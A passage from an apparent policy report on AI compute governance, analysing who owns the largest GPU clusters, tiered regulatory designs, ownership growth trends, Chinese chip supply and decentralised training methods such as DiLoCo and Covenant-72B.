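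Ball doubts that technology companies are the main threat, because in recent decades they have rarely lobbied for new barriers to competition. He worries more that groups such as lawyers and the healthcare industry would use a central AI regulator to slow products that threaten their incomes. He proposes instead that the government authorise competing private oversight bodies, which developers could choose to join in exchange for some protection from lawsuits. Competition could make any one body harder to capture, though developers would have an obvious reason to choose the most lenient.

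Compute rules are too new to show which concern is more justified. Sastry and colleagues recommend public consultation, judicial review and protection for whistleblowers, which would help against either kind of influence.

### Trusting the operators and the governments

The operators on the list may be the ones whose conduct worries people most. Scher and colleagues fear that control of superintelligence could end up with between one and ten people at a private company. Smaller holders are irrelevant to that fear. A regulator that shares this fear has good reason to focus on the largest operators, but it shouldn't rely on what they report about themselves.

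Inspectors could gather independent evidence by comparing an operator's chip count with the manufacturers' sales records and by using their own sensors instead of the operator's. These checks work less well if the suspect is the government itself, because it can exempt its own data centers or tell its inspectors to ignore them. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to suspect each other of hiding chips, so their proposed treaty relies on both countries' intelligence services.

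The opposite worry is that one government could gain power over everyone else's computing. A country that makes most of the advanced chips can set conditions for buying them, as Belfield proposes, and later change those conditions for unrelated reasons. Control would be more immediate if the chips contained a remote kill switch. Ball regards on-chip controls as, at the least, a security vulnerability required by law. He points to hackers linked to China who got into American telephone networks partly through access required by law for wiretaps. He also expects such controls to encourage rival countries to build their own chips, which would eventually end the controlling country's influence.

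Sharing control would reduce any one government's power. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China could each veto decisions by the treaty's technical body, and inspectors from both would have to approve any training run above 10^22 operations. This would protect each country from the other, but every other country would depend on both unless they admitted it to the governing council.

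Leaving small holders out gives those countries some protection, because their universities and local companies would keep chips that no foreign government could switch off. This wouldn't help customers who rent from an American company that the rules cover. A rule that only required reporting would also give the controlling government less power than one that let it disable chips, but it would be less effective against an operator that refused to comply.

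### A design with three tiers

A regulator could vary duties by size, imposing full duties on the largest holders, requiring the next tier to register their chips, and relying on sellers' records for everyone else. The table uses 145,000 and 10,000 H100e as illustrative thresholds. As before, the maximum numbers assume that every owner outside the seven largest has just enough chips for its tier.

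| Holding | Duty | Maximum number of owners |
|---|---|---|
| At least 145,000 H100e | Inspections, workload checks and hardware safeguards | 37 |
| 10,000 to 145,000 H100e | Registration of chips, locations and transfers | 440 |
| Below 10,000 H100e | None for the owner; sellers keep records | Unknown |

The design combines several proposals. Belfield would register every advanced chip but give frontier developers heavier duties. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a census of existing chips that lack built-in safeguards, followed by registration above a fairly low threshold. According to the paper, the registry should be cheap and nearly complete, because a small number of multinational companies hold most of these chips and already have to keep records for export controls.

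Scher and colleagues' plan has the most detailed tiers, but they are temporary. Authorities would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100e on day 1, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. After two years, the rules would apply to every cluster above 16 H100e. Smaller holdings would stay exempt, though governments would make "reasonable efforts" to watch chip sales for signs that someone was assembling a larger cluster. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a staged approach gives countries more opportunity to hide chips before the rules cover them.

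Registration would make the exemption much safer. With a single threshold of 145,000 H100e, two exempt owners could have enough chips between them for the reference run without a regulator knowing about either. If everyone above 10,000 H100e had to register, a developer using only unregistered suppliers would need at least 15 of them. A registry would also let the regulator extend full duties quickly if smaller clusters turned out to be more dangerous than expected.

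The lowest tier would remain the least reliable, because sellers' records may not show who has a chip after several resales and some sellers will have reasons to keep poor records. Scher and colleagues suggest collecting several years of past sales data from chipmakers and from server companies such as Dell and Supermicro, which would at least show who first bought many of the chips now in use.

The three tiers wouldn't resolve the disputes about trust. A registry would give a government the names and locations of hundreds of smaller owners. The government could later use that list to restrict them, and hackers would have a reason to steal it. Sastry and colleagues recommend writing limits into the law, including limits on which companies a regulator may supervise and what information it may demand.

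## Growth trends that keep the largest clusters in few hands

A list of large operators stays useful only if the companies on it keep growing at least as fast as everyone else. Several trends help predict whether they will, but most go back only two or three years.

### Eight quarters of ownership data

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025, or about 4.6 points a year. At that rate, the share would pass 100% in 2032, so the rise has to slow at some point, but eight quarters of data don't show when. The estimates are also sensitive to revisions. Epoch AI's correction for Oracle's chips probably changed the share by almost as much as a year's growth.

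A long forecast is risky for another reason, which is that most of the chips that will exist a year from now haven't been sold yet. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate the 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 would become 52 million by the end of 2026, and 32 million of those would be new. If the hyperscalers bought only 60% of the new chips, their share would fall to

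(14.2 + 0.6 × 32) ÷ 52 ≈ 64%.

If they bought 80%, it would rise to about 77%. One year of purchases could therefore reverse nearly all of the increase since early 2024.

The evidence for 2026 is mixed. The hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data-center sales fell, but Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter, twice as much as in the second, and Google is the main buyer. Some of those TPUs were presumably for Anthropic, so not all of this growth counts toward the hyperscalers.

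The less complete survey by Pilz and colleagues goes back further, to 2019. The performance of the leading company-owned systems grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for public ones. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of about eight. This faster growth explains why universities and national laboratories no longer compete for the largest clusters, but it doesn't show whether ownership among companies became more concentrated.

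### The record for a single site

In September 2026 Epoch AI found that the record for the IT power of a single data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, from 237 megawatts at a Google site in Nebraska to 946 megawatts at Colossus 2. Three months earlier it had published a doubling time of seven months. The two figures are easy to mistake for versions of the same estimate, but the seven months refer to Epoch AI's record for computing capacity, which grew 3.3-fold a year, while the record for power grew 2.3-fold. Computing capacity grows faster because newer chips do more calculations per watt. The two rates imply an improvement of

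3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.4 times a year,

close to the 1.34 that Pilz and colleagues found for leading systems between 2019 and 2025.

The power trend rests on only six record events, three of them at Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, and the trend for computing capacity rests on only ten. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 8 to 13 months for the doubling time of power. When it varied the dates and sizes to allow for errors in its estimates, the growth rate ranged from 1.5 to 2.9 times a year.

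The growth in the largest clusters' power may soon slow. Epoch AI identified five expansions that would set new records by May 2028. The first two roughly fit the trend, but the three planned for 2028 have only about half the power the trend predicts. A line fitted to the planned records rises just 1.5-fold a year. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence of a slowdown. Its survey includes only projects already under construction, and the largest sites can go from empty land to operation in under two years, so construction may not have started on some of 2028's record-setting sites when it did the analysis.

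In June, Epoch AI predicted that no site would have meaningfully more computing capacity than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027. SpaceXAI's lead has grown since then. Colossus 2 had about 1.5 million H100e by late November, and Epoch AI projected 1.8 million for early 2027. The first site expected to pass it was Google DeepMind's Goodnight, but with 2 million planned for October 2027, it would be only about 10% larger. QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa would be clearly larger, with 3.5 million in November 2027, as would Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million in January 2028. Cedar Rapids appears to have missed its first opening date, so SpaceXAI could hold the record into 2028.

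The record for computing capacity has changed hands often, but only among Google, SpaceXAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The June data include ten sites that should have about a million H100e or more by April 2028. The five hyperscalers own seven of these and SpaceXAI owns one. The other two are Cedar Rapids, where Epoch AI can only guess who owns the chips, and G42's Stargate UAE. If the projects go ahead as planned, a 2026 list of the largest owners would miss the owners of at most two of these sites.

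SpaceXAI also shows how quickly such a list can go out of date. Elon Musk founded the company in 2023, and in September 2024 it had the largest AI data center in the world. A list of the largest owners made when the company was founded would have left it out.

### What a large cluster costs

Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 had cost $35.8 billion by the time it reached 1.1 million H100e, or about $32,200 per H100e. At the same price, a site for the reference run would cost

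145,000 × $32,200 ≈ $4.7 billion.

That is too much for a university but not for a well-funded company. IREN, the former Bitcoin miner, plans to invest about three times as much by the middle of 2027. A cluster of this size should also get cheaper. Josh You of Epoch AI writes that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If whole sites improved at the same rate, the $4.7 billion cluster would cost about $1.6 billion in 2030.

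The largest clusters, by contrast, have become more expensive. In June 2022, the most expensive system in Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* was Frontier, at a US national laboratory, with a reported cost of $200 million. Three years later it was the first Colossus site, with over $7 billion of hardware. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost of leading systems grew 1.9-fold a year. High costs therefore keep most companies from owning the largest clusters only while those clusters keep growing, because cost excludes fewer and fewer companies from clusters of any fixed size.

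Pilz and colleagues estimate that if the trends up to early 2025 continued, the leading system in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. It would perform 2×10^22 operations a second at 16-bit precision, as much as 20 million H100s. A single site would have about as much computing power as all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

Pilz and colleagues think chipmakers could probably supply the chips and investors could find the money. They consider power the main constraint, since 9 gigawatts is the output of nine nuclear reactors and no existing industrial site uses that much. To go from 946 megawatts in June 2026 to 9 gigawatts four years later, the record would have to grow by a factor of about 1.8 a year. That is slower than it has grown since mid-2024 but faster than it would grow in Epoch AI's projections of planned sites. The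 largest of those sites, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, would have about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028, so the record would have to quadruple in the following two years to reach 9 gigawatts.

Pilz and colleagues suggest that a developer that couldn't get 9 gigawatts in one place might split its training across several sites. The largest owners would still have an advantage, since they have the most large sites to connect.

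### Money, power and chip supply as barriers

Hyperscalers' capital spending has grown by about 70% a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*. The yearly totals below come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The totals from 2027 onward are analysts' forecasts, and the 2026 total must be partly a forecast too.

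| Year | Capital spending | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $154 billion | –3% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |
| 2026 | $777 billion | +87% |
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | About +40% |
| 2028–2030 | $1.1–1.2 trillion a year | Roughly flat |

Epoch AI's total for 2025 is higher, at nearly $500 billion, probably because it includes new finance leases. Josh You expects AI capital spending by all companies to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1% of world economic output.

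The flat forecasts for 2028 to 2030 deserve little weight, because analysts have been far off even within a single year. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's consensus forecast for 2026 spending rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. If the flat forecasts are right, though, the site that Pilz and colleagues project would be hard to pay for. Five companies spending $1.2 trillion a year average $240 billion each, so one $200 billion site would take most of a company's budget for a year.

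Most companies cannot afford to build a record-size site, but a newcomer can borrow, sell shares or lease, as Anthropic has done. Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic's expansion in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to adding more frontier compute.

Power is harder to get quickly, which gives an advantage to companies that can afford their own generators. SpaceXAI used mobile generators at the first Colossus site because the local grid was too small. For Colossus 2, it put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that developers of the largest new proposals still planned to generate all their power off the grid.

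Many companies want to build large data centers. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals for data centers above 100 megawatts in the first half of 2026, despite local opposition and problems with power and equipment. North America's share of the proposed power fell to 64%, from 80% in 2025. Many proposals are never built, and several can belong to one company, so the count is a poor guide to the number of future owners. The shift away from North America matters more to an American regulator, who would have less direct authority over sites abroad.

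Buyers also need a supplier willing to fill their orders. Nvidia relies on other companies to make the memory for its chips and to do the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. Epoch AI found that these two steps limited AI chip production in 2025. When chips are scarce, Nvidia's choice of customers affects who can build a large cluster. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that xAI had secured its allocation of Nvidia chips for Colossus 2 but still had to raise the money for them.

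That example suggests allocation doesn't always favour the hyperscalers. Google and Amazon design chips that compete with Nvidia's, which gives Nvidia a reason to support other customers, and in 2026 its sales to those other customers grew much faster. Chip supply is the only one of the three barriers that a single company could choose to lower for a newcomer.

### How far two developers' share could grow

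The leading developers' share of compute could rise even if ownership became less concentrated. Josh You gives a simple illustration. OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's stock triples. Their share then grows by a factor of 4 ÷ 3 each year. It doubles in

ln 2 ÷ ln(4 ÷ 3) ≈ 2.4 years,

and after five years it reaches

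20% × (4 ÷ 3)^5 ≈ 84%.

These results match his rounded figures of 2.5 years and about 80%. His starting point is reasonable too, since Epoch AI's later estimates for the two companies add up to about 2.9 million H100e, or 18% of the 16 million that were probably running at the end of 2025.

The illustration depends heavily on its assumed growth rates. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, but its internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power would grow 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2025, down from threefold. With more efficient chips, its compute would grow about 3.5-fold a year. The world's compute has also been growing more slowly than the illustration assumes.

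| Two developers' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Share after 2.5 years | Share after 5 years | Time to reach 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 41% | 84% | 5.6 years |
| 4× | 2.6× | 59% | Impossible | 3.7 years |
| 3.5× | 2.6× | 42% | 88% | 5.4 years |
| 3× | 2.6× | 29% | 41% | 11 years |

None of these paths can continue indefinitely, because two companies can't use more than all the compute there is. They would hit practical limits well before that, since Google and Meta need chips for search and advertising, and other developers would bid for what was left. Once the two developers' growth was limited by the world's supply, quadrupling their compute every year would require the world's supply to quadruple as well. If chips became 30% more cost-effective each year, spending would have to grow by a factor of

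4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1

a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $29 trillion in 2030, or roughly a quarter of what the world produces today. Josh You concludes that such growth would be possible only if AI itself greatly accelerated the economy. Otherwise the developers' growth has to slow within a few years.

For a regulator, the path to 40% or 60% matters more than the limit. If OpenAI and Anthropic used half of the world's compute, a rule naming only those two would cover half of it, regardless of who owned the chips. But the same growth could make a list of owners less complete, because both developers now rent from many smaller companies.

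### If investment fell

Hyperscalers' capital spending is growing much faster than their operating cash flow. In Epoch AI's analysis of company filings up to early 2026, operating cash flow grew by 23% a year, and capital spending was on course to overtake it around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's spending already exceeded its cash flow, and Amazon's was close to doing so. On the same trends, Alphabet would follow in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028.

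The companies have turned to investors for the difference. The five had raised $255 billion in shares and bonds by June 2026, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). FactSet (2026) reports that they are also relying on large leases. If investors lost confidence in AI, this money would become harder to get.

A fall in investment would tend to preserve the existing pattern of ownership, unless owners had to sell chips they already had. The stock of chips wouldn't shrink, at least at first, and new purchases would change ownership shares less. Suppose the world has 52 million H100e at the end of 2026, the hyperscalers still own 71%, and spending on chips then drops by half. Because each dollar buys 30% more, buyers would add about 21 million H100e in 2027, and the total would grow by 40%. If the hyperscalers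 bought between 50% and 90% of the new chips, their share would end the year between 65% and 76%. If the stock instead grew 2.6-fold again, the same range of purchases would put their share between 58% and 83%.

The hyperscalers are better placed than most to keep buying. All five are profitable, and The Decoder reports that all except Oracle have large cash reserves. Neoclouds that depend on borrowing would probably have to cut back sooner. State-backed buyers might not, since a government could keep spending for strategic reasons after private investors stopped.

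Over several years, a downturn could have the opposite effect. If nobody built anything larger than Colossus 2, the cost of matching its 1.5 million H100e would fall from about $47 billion to about $22 billion in three years, assuming the same 30% yearly improvement. More companies could then afford a cluster that size. Renting would also become cheaper. At $1 an hour, half the rate assumed earlier, the chips for the reference run would cost about $350 million. More developers could then attempt a frontier run, even if a list of owners stayed accurate.

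### Failed builders and antitrust action

If a company that borrowed to build its clusters failed, the effect on ownership would be more direct. Its creditors would probably sell the newest clusters whole, and few companies could buy a very large one. A site like Stargate Abilene would be worth about $33 billion new at Colossus 2's cost per H100e. Even at half price, the likely buyers would be other hyperscalers, a leading developer or a group of investors. A sale to a hyperscaler or developer would concentrate ownership further, while investors might appoint an operator that no regulator had dealt with. Older, air-cooled servers would be easier to sell in small lots, and those sales are the most likely way for a downturn to spread chips among many owners.

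Oracle is the hyperscaler most exposed to this risk, because it has the weakest cash position and owns the chips at Abilene. It is still profitable, and OpenAI would have a strong interest in keeping the site running. If another hyperscaler took over all of Oracle's roughly 1 million H100e, the group's share of compute would stay the same and the group would have one fewer member.

Antitrust action would be more likely to add owners than to remove them, but only an extreme breakup would put many large clusters outside a regulator's rules. Suppose a court separated Google's cloud business from the rest of the company and divided Google's 5 million H100e equally between the two. Each company would have enough for 17 reference runs, so the regulator would supervise one more company and just as much compute. The court would have to split Google's fleet into at least 35 parts to leave every successor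 too small for the reference run.

Competition authorities could have more influence by blocking mergers. If neoclouds began to fail and hyperscalers offered to buy them, an authority might insist on a smaller buyer to preserve competition in cloud computing. This would keep ownership more dispersed than the market would on its own. The regulator could still keep track of the chips if the authority made the buyer register them as a condition of the sale.

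## Developments that put large clusters in more hands

A few companies can keep owning the very largest clusters while many others acquire clusters above any fixed size. In 2025, a training run like Grok 4's needed one of the biggest clusters in the world. Within a few years, a fairly ordinary cluster will be enough, regardless of who owns the largest ones. A short list of the largest clusters' owners can therefore stay accurate while missing more and more of the companies that could carry out a run of that size.

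### A fixed size in a growing market

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100e. The 145,000 H100e of the reference run were about 2.2% of the world's stock at the end of 2024 and 0.7% a year later. After another year of growth, their share would be 0.24% if the stock tripled again, or 0.28% if it grew 2.6-fold.

The next table compares this fixed size with one that equals the reference run at the end of 2025 and grows fivefold a year, as frontier training compute does. As before, the maximum numbers assume that every owner other than the largest identified ones has just enough chips. The 2024 row assumes that the hyperscalers owned two-thirds of the stock, and the 2026 row assumes that ownership shares stay at 2025 levels.

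| End of year | World stock | Owners with 145,000 H100e | Size of a frontier run | Owners with enough for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6.7 million H100e | At most 20 | 29,000 H100e | At most 75 |
| 2025 | 20 million | At most 37 | 145,000 | At most 37 |
| 2026 | 60 million | At most 100 | 725,000 | At most 25 |

The maximum for the fixed size grows fivefold in two years, while the maximum for the frontier run falls by two-thirds.

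The real numbers are much lower, but they probably move in the same directions. Based on the owners whose holdings are roughly known, perhaps five to seven companies had at least 145,000 H100e at the end of 2024, and perhaps eight to twelve did a year later, including Megaspeed and one or more Chinese companies. By the end of 2026, 15 to 25 companies seems plausible. That is still "a few dozen" at most, but another year or two of similar growth would take the number well beyond that.

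A company can cross a fixed threshold just by growing as fast as the market. If the total stock of AI compute triples in a year, an owner with 48,000 H100e that keeps its share will have 145,000 by the end of that year.

### Neoclouds

Neoclouds are the companies most likely to become new operators of large clusters. The 15 largest US and European ones after CoreWeave averaged at most 57,000 H100e at the end of 2025, so an average one growing at the market's rate would pass 145,000 during 2026. Most are presumably below the average, because a few large companies raise it.

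Some have contracts that would take them over the line with a single customer. Anthropic's deal with Nscale is worth up to $44.6 billion and runs into 2033. Spread over seven years, that is about $6.4 billion a year. At $2 an hour for each H100e, it would rent

$6.4 billion ÷ ($2 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 360,000 H100e.

The same calculation gives about 340,000 for Lambda, the other neocloud with a contract of this size. Both companies would stay above 145,000 even if Anthropic paid twice that price.

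A regulator may get little warning of a new large cluster. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to install new hardware and start earning money from it. Epoch AI reports that this had fallen to weeks by late 2025. A registry that owners update once a year could miss a new cluster for most of its first year.

For now, the new owners mostly rent to companies that already used large clusters. Anthropic added CoreWeave as a supplier in April 2026, and Microsoft rents from neoclouds and passes some of the capacity on to its own customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. These contracts spread ownership of the hardware without giving many more developers access to a large cluster. That could change in the early 2030s, when the contracts end and the neoclouds have hundreds of thousands of older chips to rent to other customers.

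### Developers as owners, and chips from new sellers

Until recently, xAI was the only major independent AI developer that owned most of its compute. Anthropic's planned TPU purchases, which could amount to nearly 1.4 million H100e, would make it one of the world's larger owners. OpenAI has reportedly considered investing in its own hardware too. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have access to 5–6 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2026. With OpenAI's 2025 mix of chips, 5 gigawatts would run about 4.6 million H100e, and OpenAI would need to own only 3% of that to carry out the reference run.

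This change is quick but easy to handle, because it adds only two or three names that any regulator already knows.

The sale of TPUs to outsiders may matter more in the long run. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. If a tenth of that amount went to buyers other than Google each quarter, they would receive 200,000 H100e every three months, which is more than one reference cluster. Fluidstack already has a TPU site of 293,000 H100e at Lake Mariner, and AMD plans to start deliveries to Anthropic in 2027. A newcomer that Nvidia turns away or makes wait is increasingly able to buy chips elsewhere. There are still few manufacturers, though, so a regulator could collect sales records from all of them.

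### State-backed projects and resold chips

State-backed projects outside the Gulf are individually smaller. Nvidia's "sovereign AI" customers may have bought about 1.3 million H100e in 2025, enough for nine reference clusters if pooled, but these buyers are spread across many countries and include rival companies. Mistral's new French cluster has 13,800 chips, or about 35,000 H100e. If it tripled every year, it would pass 145,000 H100e in about 15 months. A few national champions could plausibly reach the reference run in 2027 or 2028. A government that paid for one might resist foreign inspectors. Gulf buyers such as G42, and former Bitcoin miners that own chips, such as IREN, add a few more candidates.

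Resale is the slowest way for large clusters to reach new owners. Owners have had little reason to sell while rental prices were rising, and SpaceXAI kept the chips at Colossus 1 even after finding them inefficient for training.

Owners will eventually need the space and power for newer hardware, and may sell their older chips. The chips in use at the end of 2024 came to about 6.7 million H100e. If owners sold a fifth of them by 2029, buyers would get 1.3 million H100e, again enough for nine reference runs. But old chips need more electricity for the same work. An H100 and its share of the server take about 1,450 watts, compared with 880 watts per H100e for a B300. Carrying out the reference run on used H100s would take about 210 megawatts of IT power, and the buyer would have to rebuild the network between the racks. Few buyers of second-hand servers have a site like that, so they are more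 likely to use the chips for inference.

### What China can make for itself

Chinese companies owned only about 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI finds that their share had been falling. But a domestic supply of chips could create large owners that American licensing doesn't cover.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. These would amount to 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. That would still be enough for six reference runs a year if all the chips went into large clusters and performed to specification.

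Neither condition holds. Half of the chips are a version with slower memory that Huawei designed for processing users' prompts. Its newest chips calculate about half as fast as an H100, so the reference run would need about 290,000 of them. Huawei plans to sell systems of 8,192 chips with fast internal links, and a developer would need 36 of these systems. The software is also immature. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but it failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia.

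The main limit on Chinese AI chip production is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that keeps a chip supplied with data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before US export controls tightened in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects these to run out in 2026. Chinese-made memory could support only about 240,000 of this year's chips. With domestic memory alone, Huawei would make about 1 million H100 equivalents a year by 2028. An optimistic scenario puts production at 12 to 18 million in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

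Chinese chip production will therefore add to the number of clusters above a fixed size much sooner than it produces one of the world's largest. Huawei's sites at Wuhu and Horinger should both be near 145,000 H100e around the start of 2028, but a Chinese cluster built on domestic chips is unlikely to rival the largest American cluster before 2030.

Imports could speed this up. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting 3 million H200s to China in 2026 would give it computing power that it could not produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so 3 million would be enough for 20 reference runs. That is also three times as many chips as the Institute for Progress thinks the January 2026 rule could allow. US export policy has far more influence than Huawei's production on the number of new Chinese owners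 in the next two years.

### Why distance slows training

So far, each new owner has had to assemble 145,000 H100e for itself. If small clusters could work together, nobody would need to.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training*, a 2025 paper on the governance of these methods, separates two cases that the word "decentralised" tends to blur: *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats hyperscalers that link their own distant clusters apart from communities that train models over the internet. The technical problem is the same in both. The usual method gives every site a full copy of the model and a different part of each batch of data, and the sites must combine their results before the next batch. The time lost at each exchange is roughly

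signal delay + (size of the update ÷ bandwidth).

Bandwidth is the main constraint on training a model over the internet. Distance adds little delay, because signals in optical fibre cover 1,000 kilometres in about 5 milliseconds. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, as an example. At 32 bits per weight, sending and receiving one update over a home connection of 60 megabits a second takes about eight days. The model needed about 235,000 updates, so training it this way would take about 5,000 years.

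A large owner can spread a training run across distant sites by buying enough bandwidth to connect them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across 23 American sites, joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. The signal delay is 24 milliseconds. With links of 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, a full exchange takes about 220 milliseconds, while each batch takes nearly 5 seconds to process. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centers, and would lengthen a 100-day run by five days at most.

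The design is hypothetical, but companies have tried parts of it. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-weight model across two data centers 1,000 kilometres apart, and Microsoft is connecting its largest AI sites. According to *PowerScale* (2026), deployments like Microsoft's are inefficient and fragile on an ordinary long-distance network because they split the model across sites.

Dedicated fibre helps companies that already own several big sites, so it doesn't put frontier training in many more hands. But such a company can use it to get around a per-site threshold more easily, by connecting several smaller sites.

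### Methods that cut communication

Small holders can't lay their own fibre, so they have to send less data. Most recent systems build on DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, say 100, without contacting the others. The sites then compare how far their copies have moved:

average change = mean over all sites of (old weights − new weights).

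DiLoCo adds momentum when it applies this average to the old weights, so changes that keep pointing the same way build up over several rounds. This produces a much better model than an ordinary update, which would just subtract the average and so amount to averaging the sites' models. Exchanging results every 100 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic by a factor of 100. The researchers extended the interval to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality.

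Developers can shrink each exchange further by rounding the numbers to fewer bits, sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for a later round, or sending the model in pieces while training continues.

Even with these savings, every site must wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also from Google, describes a method that removes this wait. Once enough sites are ready, a central program combines their updates, giving more influence to sites that have processed more data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Google used the method to train a 12-billion-weight model across four American regions. The links carried 2–5 gigabits a second, and the model matched one trained in a single data center.

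Google's main motive was reliability. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, a single cluster did useful work 40% of the time, even though it could shrink to exclude broken parts. Splitting the chips into 16 independent groups raised this to 86%. The paper's real training runs used only thousands of chips. If the result holds at full scale, the largest developers will have their own reasons to improve a method that small holders could also use.

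The methods have a price in model quality, which grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, so that matching a single cluster takes 1.5 times as much. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, n sites need

1.5^(log₈ n)

times as much compute. This can replace the guess, used earlier, that splitting the reference run among exempt holders would waste half the computing time. With 10,000 H100e each, a developer would need about 28 holders and 1.9 times the compute, which is close to that guess. With 1,000 H100e each, it would need about 480 holders and 3.3 times the compute. The experiments involved far smaller models, so both results are rough.

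### The largest run over the internet

The largest well-documented training run across unrelated participants produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 20 participants at a time trained the model over ordinary internet connections. Each had to supply at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Anyone could join, and at least 70 did at some point. A program tested whether a participant's update improved the model and rewarded useful work through a blockchain, so the participants didn't have to trust one another.

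The participants exchanged results every 30 steps and sent only 64 of every 4,096 values. Each value took 14 bits, including its position, instead of the usual 32. The compression was therefore

(4,096 ÷ 64) × (32 ÷ 14) ≈ 146-fold.

Every 20 minutes of training needed only 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. In 2024, a similar project trained INTELLECT-1, a model one-seventh the size, and kept its chips busy about 82% of the time.

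Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, slightly more than Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. It was thus competitive with a leading open model of about three years earlier. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, or piece of text, and Covenant-72B processed 1.1 trillion tokens. It therefore used

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8×10^23 operations,

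about a thousandth of the reference run. Its 160 or so chips were equivalent to roughly 400 H100s, which would need about a century for the reference run.

The hardware requirement also keeps most volunteers out. Taking part in Covenant-72B costs about $50 an hour, according to *Orion-100B*, in which Macrocosmos, a competing developer, announces its own larger model. Participants need machines this expensive because each machine holds the whole model. Splitting the model among participants avoids this. Pluralis trained a model that way on more than 1,700 consumer graphics chips, but the model had only 7.5 billion weights.

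Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pretraining. For INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines ran copies of a 32-billion-weight model to generate attempts at problems, using four times as much compute as the machines that updated the weights. The copies could be several training steps out of date. Reinforcement learning still requires a good pretrained model, but developers can download one.

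### How long the gap could last

Epoch AI finds that decentralised runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If this continued, they would reach the size of the reference run in

ln 1,050 ÷ ln 20 ≈ 2.3 years

from March 2026, or around the middle of 2028. Catching up with the frontier itself would take until about 2031, because the frontier keeps moving.

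Epoch AI doubts that the trend will last that long because it expects a shortage of participants' hardware, though it considers the bandwidth problem largely solvable. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2×10^25 operations in 100 days at its peak, a twenty-fifth of the reference run. The Bitcoin network is a more worrying comparison, because its members have invested about $30 billion in equipment, enough to fund a run of 3×10^27 operations if spent on AI chips. But Bitcoin miners get paid, and nobody has shown that a decentralised AI project could earn enough to attract that much money.

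A group of 20 or 30 medium-sized data centers with fast business connections is a more realistic danger than thousands of volunteers. Suppose 28 of them trained a model with 1 trillion weights, using Covenant-72B's compression. Each update would be about 220 gigabits. At 10 gigabits a second, a site could send its own update in 22 seconds and receive the other 27 in about 10 minutes. Bandwidth would not stop the group, because faster links or training that continues during the exchange would make this delay tolerable. But the group would have to pay for nearly twice the compute and sign 28 contracts, and no one has yet tested the method with clusters of this size.

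The two kinds of run call for different responses. A regulator can trace a commercial group's owners, contracts and electricity bills. An open internet run is easy to notice because every participant can see where the others store their updates, but a regulator would have no single operator to order to stop.

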